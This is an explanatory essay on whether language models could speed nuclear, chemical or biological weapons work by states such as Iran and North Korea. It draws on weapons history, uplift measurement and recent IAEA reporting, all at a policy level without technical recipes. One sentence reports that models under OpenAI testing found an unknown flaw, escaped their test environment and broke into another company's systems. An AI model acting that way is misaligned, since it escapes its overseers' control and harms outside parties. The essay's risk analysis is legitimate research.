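# Could language models help states such as Iran and North Korea build weapons of mass destruction?

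## What does it mean for a language model to give a state "uplift"?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code by calculating what is most likely to follow a given input. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet, and then adjust it for particular uses, as Puscas explains in *Large Language Models and International Security* (2024), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. That writing includes a good deal of physics, chemistry and biology, some of it relevant to weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). Specialists usually add radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and abbreviate the four as CBRN.

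Much of the concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction has been about lone attackers or small groups. But states could build these weapons long before language models existed. They made every nuclear weapon in existence and the large chemical and biological arsenals of the twentieth century. The open question is how much difference a model makes to a state, usually called "uplift", for example by letting a government succeed where it would have failed, or finish in ten years instead of fifteen.

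### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much a model improves an actor's chance of succeeding at a task, or the speed or quality of its work, over what the actor could achieve without the model. That baseline includes search engines, textbooks and any scientists the actor employs. Uplift can therefore differ enormously between users and tasks.

As a hypothetical example, building a pipe organ requires know-how as well as other resources, such as a workshop, metal, timber, money and helpers. If a lack of either would stop the job, the chance of success is the chance that the know-how is sufficient multiplied by the chance that the other resources are in place. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logic to multiply the chances of success at each stage of a cyberattack. Suppose a language model improves the know-how and leaves the other resources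 unchanged.

| Who, and what job | Know-how, without and with the model | Everything else | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur in a borrowed workshop, repairing an organ | 10% → 60% | 90% | 9% → 54% | 45 points |
| Firm of organ builders, repairing an organ | 95% → 97% | 100% | 95% → 97% | 2 points |
| Amateur in a garage, building a new organ | 2% → 12% | 5% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.5 points |
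| Firm of organ builders, building an unfamiliar type of organ | 50% → 80% | 90% | 45% → 72% | 27 points |

The model helps the amateur a great deal with repairing pipe organs, but it hardly helps the firm, which already had nearly all the knowledge the model could provide. The firm gains more when the task is building new organs, because it has a foundry and the model happens to supply what it lacked. The amateur learns a lot but still has no foundry.

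The table also shows why the choice of measure matters. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to express uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. By that measure the amateur's two gains are identical, sixfold each, although one is ninety times the other in percentage points. The garage amateur's sixfold gain also looks far more alarming than the firm's 1.6, although the firm's gain is much larger in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute figures on the grounds that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and it is surely right where states are concerned. When the baseline is zero the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that someone can now do something previously out of reach. That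 is a sensible warning sign for novices, but it would seldom appear for a state with a weapons programme, because such a state seldom starts from zero.

The table leaves out time. If an organ firm was certain to finish in ten years and now finishes in six, a measure of success alone shows no gain. For a state under watch, finishing four years sooner may be the whole benefit.

A measure of uplift also depends on the date of its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the most risk-enabling models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's rules for catastrophic risks, a footnote to one threshold gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example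 of the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead rates the Beam model's contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial relative to existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's oversight.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different questions. Suppose five models in a row each add three percentage points to an actor's chances. Each model looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they add fifteen points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this worry as a "boiling frog" dynamic. A company deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably ask what that model adds to the existing ones. But judging whether language models as a class help Iran or North Korea requires measuring the total increase from the older baseline.

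Measuring against that older baseline is getting harder. Researchers usually give one group a model and another group ordinary internet access, then compare the results. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report their chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that people in the second group can open a chatbot at home. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running these experiments, and heard about the same problem with shifting baselines. They also call "human uplift" a misnomer, since some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that organisations use the word differently: the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance,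 the UK's AI safety institute to help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, to differences between successive versions of a model.

### Knowledge, and everything else

The know-how column includes two kinds of knowledge that weapons historians consider important to distinguish. People can write down explicit knowledge and pass it on as text, figures or code. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice or from working beside someone experienced, and it is hard to write down. In organ building, for example, the dimensions of a pipe are explicit knowledge, while a voicer's skill in adjusting its sound by cutting the mouth a little, listening and cutting again is tacit. Two firms with the same drawings can therefore produce very different instruments.

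A language model can help with more than explicit knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can coach a user in real time over video and audio. A plausible reason is that much supposedly tacit knowledge is just scattered. Experienced people have described their failures and fixes in thousands of places, and a model can bring together what nobody had collected. The user still has to practise, and how much the remaining skill matters for a given weapon has to be judged from the history of actual programmes.

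Besides knowledge, a weapons programme needs materials and equipment, years of funding, an organisation that can keep thousands of people working to one plan, secrecy, and leaders who want the weapon enough to accept the consequences. For nuclear weapons, the hardest material to get is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of the device, and producing it is also the most visible part of the work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor to a gate set at a certain height. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder of expertise and resources, part of which it has already built, and AI can add rungs. AI can explain uranium enrichment, for instance, but it supplies neither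 the plant nor the fissile material.

The two columns are connected, because better know-how means fewer failed attempts and so less wasted money and material. But advice cannot substitute for a government's decision to go ahead.

### What a state has, and what it risks

A state already has most of what it needs to build these weapons. It has universities and laboratories, and scientists it can assign to a problem for a decade. Its intelligence services can steal designs or buy equipment through front companies. It can also run models on its own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use, though so can anyone with an open-weight model and suitable hardware. A lone attacker doesn't have a government's laboratories, scientists or spies, but may not need them, since one person planning one attack doesn't need a reliable arsenal or missiles to deliver it.

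A lone attacker risks arrest, but a state has more to lose because others can watch its territory and put pressure on its economy. Discovery can lead to sanctions or bombing. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A model might therefore help a state by saving time or by letting a smaller, less noticeable team do the work, and tests of novices would not detect that help. There is little evidence on this, because governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and the published uplift trials mostly recruit individuals.

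AI companies' safety rules don't fit states well. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger protections are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two for CBRN weapons, one about help for people with basic technical training and one about substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. The July 2026 version no longer names states in its weapons thresholds. The upper one now concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and depends on whether the model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. It covers only chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no threshold of their own, although a broader threshold for automated research includes weapons development among its fields.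 A team of that size is much smaller than a national programme, so a finding that a model falls below the threshold is little evidence of whether it would help a state.

States such as Iran and North Korea are often called "rogue states", a political and mostly American label. Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, the Clinton administration made rogue states a theme of its foreign policy in the 1990s, and US officials have at various times applied the term to Iran, North Korea, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Syria, Cuba and others. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but it came back under George W. Bush. Critics have also applied it to the United States. The label reflects Washington's view of a government's conduct, not what that government's laboratories can do, and it groups Iran with North Korea although their positions are quite different.

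The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may pursue civilian nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members keep this promise through inspections and monitoring meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material. These checks are called IAEA safeguards and are unrelated to model safeguards, the refusals and filters that AI developers use against misuse. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and a member may leave on three months' notice. Separate conventions ban biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons convention has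 an inspectorate.

The same language model could make a large difference to one state's nuclear program and none to another's, because the two may start from different positions. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Nuclear uplift there would mean more or better weapons, in a country that inspectors cannot enter. Iran has been a member of the treaty since 1970 and has never tested a nuclear device. Uplift there would mean a first weapon, or a shorter path to one, in a country whose rivals have shown they will bomb it to prevent that.

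### Stewart's framework

An early attempt to list what a model might contribute, across all CBRN weapons, is Ian Stewart's *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It distinguishes five kinds of help:

- Planning a production process: breaking it into steps and listing the expertise and equipment each one calls for. Stewart thought this would add little, since books and websites probably covered it already.
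- Technical assistance when something goes wrong, working from the user's description, log files or pictures. In 2024 models could diagnose text logs, and Stewart expected images and video to follow soon.
- Writing code to evaluate designs or simulate a step. Stewart expected this to be one of the main areas of assistance.
- Designing parts, which models of the time appeared unable to do.
- Sending parts to a manufacturing service, which was then hypothetical.

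There are also some questions to ask of any output. Is it relevant to CBRN weapons? Does the model contribute something new, especially tacit knowledge, or does it repackage what anyone could find online? Would blocking the output be proportionate, given that the same answer may help honest engineers? Does the law, especially export control, already forbid it? Is blocking it practical now that open models are spreading?

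The answers change when the user is a state. Repackaged information is even less useful to a government with its own technical libraries, so planning help hardly matters. Troubleshooting and simulation remain more useful because they help with problems that trained people get stuck on. Restrictions are also much less practical. A refusal by a commercial chatbot is only a nuisance to a state that can run an open-weight model instead, and Stewart acknowledged that governments might train their own specialised models for weapons work. The framework excludes those models and covers only products that companies sell.

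The categories in Stewart's paper have held up better than its conclusions, which date from the era of GPT-4. As evidence that models could not design real objects, Stewart pointed to the paper's cover, an AI-generated image of a control room with gibberish lettering. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a 2025 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Stewart guessed that models would at first serve as a front end to existing specialist software, and AI agents now operate such tools in biology and chemistry. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. CSIS treats the episode as a sign of how far AI cyber capabilities have already advanced.

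None of those feats is a weapon, and AI companies mostly lack the knowledge to estimate uplift from them. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), from Stewart's institute, says that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that experts on weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates a concrete risk.

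## How much of building a nuclear weapon is a knowledge problem?

Language models could matter a great deal if a lack of knowledge has kept most countries from building nuclear weapons. They would matter less if those countries mainly lacked fissile material, industry, or the ability to keep a large project on course. Historians and political scientists have debated this for decades, mostly without AI in mind, using evidence from one experiment and about seventeen national programmes.

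### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other countries would get the bomb. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two that designed America's nuclear weapons, began testing whether such a country could design one without access to classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes US government records, has collected the declassified records of this work.

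Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but they had to stay away from classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a facial expression would give something away. All three held security clearances because US law made any weapon design they produced secret from the moment it existed. The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three.

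Officials called the experiment a success. A State Department notice announced that three young physicists working part-time had achieved a "workable" design. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, had told him and Selden that their device would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Two reviewers at Livermore, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, however, thought the three physicists' confidence in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. The laboratory's own calculations, which used software the physicists never had, disagreed with theirs. Censors have blacked out the details, so outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence the design would have worked, and that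 citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design is close to misleading. In records released since then, more officials call the experiment a success, which makes a complete dud less likely, but the records still don't include the calculations.

The missing pages limit the experiment far less than the fact that nobody built anything. The three assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and a supply of fissile material. An appendix on costs listed producing that material as the major expense, with plants costing about $60 million in the dollars of the time and needing several hundred people to run them. A government in a hurry might also have chosen an easier kind of weapon. Eby and Germain noted that the physicists had picked the harder of two kinds, partly because they found it a more interesting problem.

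When someone at a briefing asked whether another three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Needing people that able would be a real obstacle for a small group of amateurs but a modest one for a state, which can pick its best graduates and give them three years.

The experiment gives a rough baseline for measuring uplift in one stage of the work, the design on paper. If the physicists had had a modern language model and finished in six months, the Nth country would have saved a few years of three people's time. Whether it got its bomb any sooner would depend on the plants. If those took eight years to build and run, and the designers worked at the same time, the country would still have waited eight years.

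### What designers know and can't write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), makes the best-known argument that written information is not enough to build a nuclear weapon. They argued that designers also need skill that documents don't convey, so the common claim that the world can never forget how to make the bomb is largely wrong. If designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

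Their evidence is partly historical. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the original project.

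The other part of the evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who by then had programs of up to a million lines of code running on the world's most powerful supercomputers. The designers were emphatic that the software had not replaced human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. The historian Michael Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Dennis also recounts that when Livermore was new, in the 1950s, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

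Several facts weaken this evidence a little. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, so the four years don't measure how long it took to learn the design. The first Soviet and British tests both worked, so two teams rebuilt the missing skill by themselves. Livermore's beginners failed partly because they insisted on weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, a mistake that a country content to copy could avoid. And designers facing retirements and shrinking budgets after the Cold War had some reason to stress how hard they would be to replace.

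A bigger problem is that the skills in those interviews were for building a superpower's arsenal, refined over hundreds of tests, while a new nuclear state can settle for much less. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did. Dennis argues, more defensibly, that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but does not usually stop.

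The need for tacit knowledge also shrinks with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with one unusually gifted technician. Companies later built the skill into machines, and now anyone with a little training can use the method. Language models could reduce the need for tacit knowledge further, but they have less to learn from in bomb design, because designers recorded their failures and fixes in classified reports, if they wrote them down at all. A model is likely to be more useful in the ordinary fields that a weapons programme draws on, such as metallurgy and electronics, where practitioners have published freely for a century.

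States have mostly acquired practical skill by sending people abroad to learn it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign civilian laboratories, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After 1991 there was no mass exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to countries such as Libya and North Korea, although Western governments had feared one.

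### Why later programmes did worse

Building a nuclear weapon seems to have become harder even as the knowledge of how to do it has spread, which suggests that knowledge is not the main obstacle. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seventeen projects in countries whose leaders had clearly committed to getting the bomb. All seven that began before about 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years.

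Hymans rejects some obvious explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force at about the right time, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown had begun. Money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed were on average richer per head at the start than those that succeeded. George Tenet, a former CIA director, once estimated the cost of becoming a nuclear power at a hundred million dollars, and Iraq spent about ten times that without getting a weapon.

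Hymans blames management. In the early projects, even Stalin's, scientists and engineers had considerable control over their own work. Most later projects belonged to states that Hymans, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, calls "neopatrimonial," where a strongman rules through personal loyalty and few institutions constrain him. Such leaders promote flatterers and interfere in technical decisions, and they interfere more the more they want the bomb.

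China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting, even though Mao's government was prone to political meddling. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the experts from politics and finished three years early. The Cultural Revolution began two years later, and scientists in other programmes, including the one for nuclear submarines, ended up working on farms. Hymans argues that under a merely competent manager, China would have missed its chance to build the bomb.

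Hymans's theory probably claims too much. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) says the cases show the value of good management, but calls the book's general theory of efficiency a far more ambitious thesis. The theory draws on only seventeen cases, and the later projects differed from the early ones in other ways, such as the need for secrecy. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that export controls and inspections also had an effect in recent years. North Korea's success fits the theory poorly too, although Hymans says only that such states are slower and fail more often, not that they can't build a weapon.

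### Iraq and Libya

The failed nuclear weapons programmes that scholars have studied most closely are Iraq's and Libya's. Neither country was short of money, and both received international assistance, including from the IAEA, as Asmussen notes in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of Braut-Hegghammer's book on the two programmes.

In Hymans's account, Iraq's secret project began in earnest after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and its scientists were at first enthusiastic. Over the following years, Saddam Hussein's government demoralized them with distrust and bullying, and the project came to depend on foreign suppliers, who exploited it. By the 1991 Gulf War it had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. A crash effort to build a single bomb within months, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, made almost no progress. When the American bombing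 began, the government made its leading nuclear workers stay in their buildings as human shields.

Outsiders underestimated Iraq's project before the war and overestimated it afterwards. Western intelligence services initially missed most of it. Dennis thinks they misjudged the Iraqis' skill and expected them to build on other countries' progress, when the Iraqis were repeating work from the 1940s. After the war, many observers believed that Iraq had been months from a bomb, which Hymans considers badly wrong.

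Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, studied Iraq and Libya using archives and interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. At the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* seminar, Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq almost succeeded in building a nuclear weapon, that Libya never came close, and that state capacity did much to explain both outcomes. State capacity means roughly whether a government has institutions that can carry out its leader's orders. Iraq had functioning universities, engineers and ministries, even though Saddam treated them badly. Libya had oil money but, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, had started with almost nothing else.

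A language model would have helped Iraq and Libya in different ways. Iraqi engineers had technical problems and the training to use good advice, while Libya had too few people to ask the questions. A model would not have cured either government's suspicion of experts, and a dictator who distrusts his scientists might even use a chatbot to overrule them. But a smaller team working with a model might have been easier to manage.

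### The Khan network

Libya was also involved in the closest thing to a historical test of giving states the knowledge ready-made. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. He took them to Pakistan and built a network of foreign suppliers for its enrichment programme. The network then began selling to other countries. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it offered Iran, Libya and North Korea centrifuge designs, centrifuges, entire enrichment plants and a design for a nuclear weapon.

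Whether Pakistan's government approved the sales is still disputed. It denied authorising them, while Khan gave varying accounts. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, the nuclear analyst David Albright said that the transfers to North Korea seemed to have had some support from higher up, but that those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by 2000. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory to a ship bound for Libya and had it intercepted, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. Clary, in *Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, describes the speech as less forthcoming about motives. Khan said that he had acted "in good faith" and that his errors were errors of judgement.

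Libya had bought a great deal but got almost none of it to work. Khan later said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Dennis wonders who in Libya could have operated the complete system that Khan apparently promised, and recalls that Muammar Gaddafi also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in the Libyan armed forces could use. Gaddafi also may not have wanted the bomb very much. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery mentions that the programme may have been partly a bargaining chip.

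Montgomery goes further and argues that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Its centrifuge plans were incomplete and inaccurate, didn't explain the designers' choices, and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue that design and took six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two. Because the customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies also learned what to look for. North Korea did better than the others, but its first test used plutonium, which the network had not supplied.

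The drawings and parts seem to have helped the buyers far less than people feared. It is much harder to show that the network slowed any of them down, because nobody knows what Iran would have done without a seller.

Montgomery expects AI to have a similarly small net effect, because new users face the same barriers of tacit knowledge, weak industry and poor governance, and because other countries respond. But unlike the stolen drawings Khan sold, a model can answer follow-up questions, so it might lower the tacit knowledge barrier a little. Advice from a model running on a state's own computers also involves no shipments to track. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Montgomery recommended going after the suppliers at the centre of networks like Khan's, since their customers lacked the tacit knowledge to manage alone, but nobody can shut down a model that a government has already downloaded.

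### Kemp's objection

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the technology itself is mostly no longer difficult. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could cover. The evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Fourteen countries had succeeded with what Kemp called "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

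The tools needed were state of the art in the 1950s, and ordinary industry now has better ones. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, mainly fear of attack and a desire for status. Most countries that could build them have chosen not to. Kemp would still keep export controls, which help against more advanced centrifuges and other ways to make a bomb.

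Kemp and Hymans agree on more than this suggests. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not. The countries that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what a poor dictatorship could do. And a state with a working centrifuge still has work to do before it has an enrichment plant, let alone a weapon. Kemp and Hymans disagree mainly about how many future governments will be as badly run as Gaddafi's. Kemp expects a small subset, while Hymans expects most of those likely to try to build a weapon.

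A language model could add little to basic enrichment if Kemp is right that nearly every state could already manage it. If Hymans is right, weapons programs could improve a great deal, but much of that improvement would have to come from how governments treat their experts.

### Where written knowledge ran short

The history looks less contradictory when each stage of a programme has its own line.

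| Stage | Was written knowledge scarce? | What else states lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and organisation | No | Lasting political will, and managers who let experts work |
| A first design on paper | Yes in the 1940s, much less by the 1960s | A few very good physicists |
| Producing fissile material | At first, but much less since the 1970s and 1980s | Industry, practical skill, money and secrecy |
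| Making and assembling a weapon | Partly, since governments keep the details secret | Hands-on experience and specialised workshops |
| Confidence that it works | Yes, for reliable or advanced weapons | Test results and experienced designers |

Public writing is scarcest on the later stages of building a weapon, where secrecy is tightest, so a model trained on it has the least to draw on there. Most failed programmes failed before reaching those stages. Iraq and Libya never produced the material for a bomb, so better knowledge of weaponisation would not have given them one. But a state that already has fissile material has finished the slowest part of the work, and any time a model saves on the rest could bring the weapon closer.

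## What do Iran and North Korea already know, and what still holds them back?

Iran and North Korea have both passed the stage where Iraq and Libya failed. North Korea has made fissile material for decades and turned it into an arsenal. Iran has never tested a weapon, but by June 2025 it had a stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. A language model would add to a lot of existing knowledge in either country, although the two countries have different gaps in that knowledge.

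### Iran's past weapons research

Most of what outsiders know about Iran's weapons research comes from IAEA investigations and documents that foreign intelligence services obtained. In November 2011 the agency published evidence that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until late 2003, when the government stopped most of it. Some of the work also had civilian uses, but the agency called other experiments "specific to nuclear weapons".

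In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA judged that Iran had coordinated the research before the end of 2003 and continued some of it afterwards, but found no credible sign of any after 2009. It concluded that Iran had not got beyond feasibility and scientific studies and certain relevant technical skills. Iran kept a large archive of the programme's papers, which Israeli agents stole from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. Iran denies that it ever sought a weapon and has called such documents forgeries.

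In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used nuclear material Iran never declared. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that a year later Iran had still not engaged with the open questions about this programme.

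American intelligence agencies have long thought that Iran's nuclear weapons programme remained suspended. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Assessment Says Iran Not Currently Developing Nuclear Weapons* describes a Biden-era finding that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In March 2025 the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the work he suspended in 2003.

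Iran has more to build on than the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had, because a government team worked on nuclear weapons for years and Iran bought documents from the Khan network. Iran would learn little from a model's explanation of the basic physics, which its scientists had mostly studied by 2003. But those scientists never finished a weapon, so they had less practical experience of the later stages than one might assume from their paperwork.

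### Enriched uranium, the strikes and the war

Natural uranium needs enrichment before it can fuel most reactors or a bomb. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Iran is the only party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%, which takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg at that level on 13 June 2025, out of almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg.

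Israel began bombing Iran that day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June but have still not seen it. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November, in which the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

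Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors by law in July 2025, agreed in September to procedures for restoring it, and cancelled that agreement in November. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount of the uranium was probably still there.

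On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. The attacks also damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. In return, sanctions would be waived but not permanently ended.

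That had not resolved the matter by late November 2026. Iran's security chief insisted that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) lists the uranium and the inspectors' lack of access as sticking points in talks that might still succeed.

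IAEA inspectors cannot confirm how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. In the quarter before the November board meeting, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They also don't know how many centrifuges Iran owns, because in February 2021, long before the bombing, they lost access to the workshops that make them. That month Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared. Without it, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no secret nuclear sites.

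Iran says inspectors lack access because of the attacks and the threat of more. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), it also argues that inspection data could reach the United States and help it choose targets, and points to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out. Iran's fear is not unreasonable after two bombing campaigns, but a government that wanted to hide uranium would give the same explanation.

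The missing uranium may also be hard for Iran to use. Some of it could be behind collapsed tunnels, and anyone digging there would be under satellite surveillance and quite possibly watched by informants.

### Can bombing destroy know-how?

After the June 2025 strikes, Grossi and several European ministers argued that bombs cannot remove Iran's nuclear knowledge and that an attack gives its government a stronger motive to use it. Iran has trained nuclear engineers for decades, its universities can train more, and it has built centrifuges before.

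An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Those estimates mostly concern facilities and don't show how long it takes to replace people.

Israel has also targeted Iran's nuclear scientists. Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, most of them linked to the nuclear programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of the old weapons effort. Iran blamed Israel for these killings. In June 2025 Israel openly attacked scientists in their homes. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said Israel had killed at least 14, which set the programme back by years. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

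Zarka had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument fits much of what historians have found about tacit knowledge. If it takes about ten years to turn a very good physicist into a weapons designer, as Dennis writes, a country can't replace its designers by hiring graduates. Iran's case may be worse, because few people there ever worked on a weapon and most of that work ended in 2003. If only twenty people still had useful experience and Israel killed ten of them, the loss would be serious even though Iran employs thousands of other nuclear workers, but ten deaths would matter much less if there were two hundred such people. The number who had that experience isn't public.

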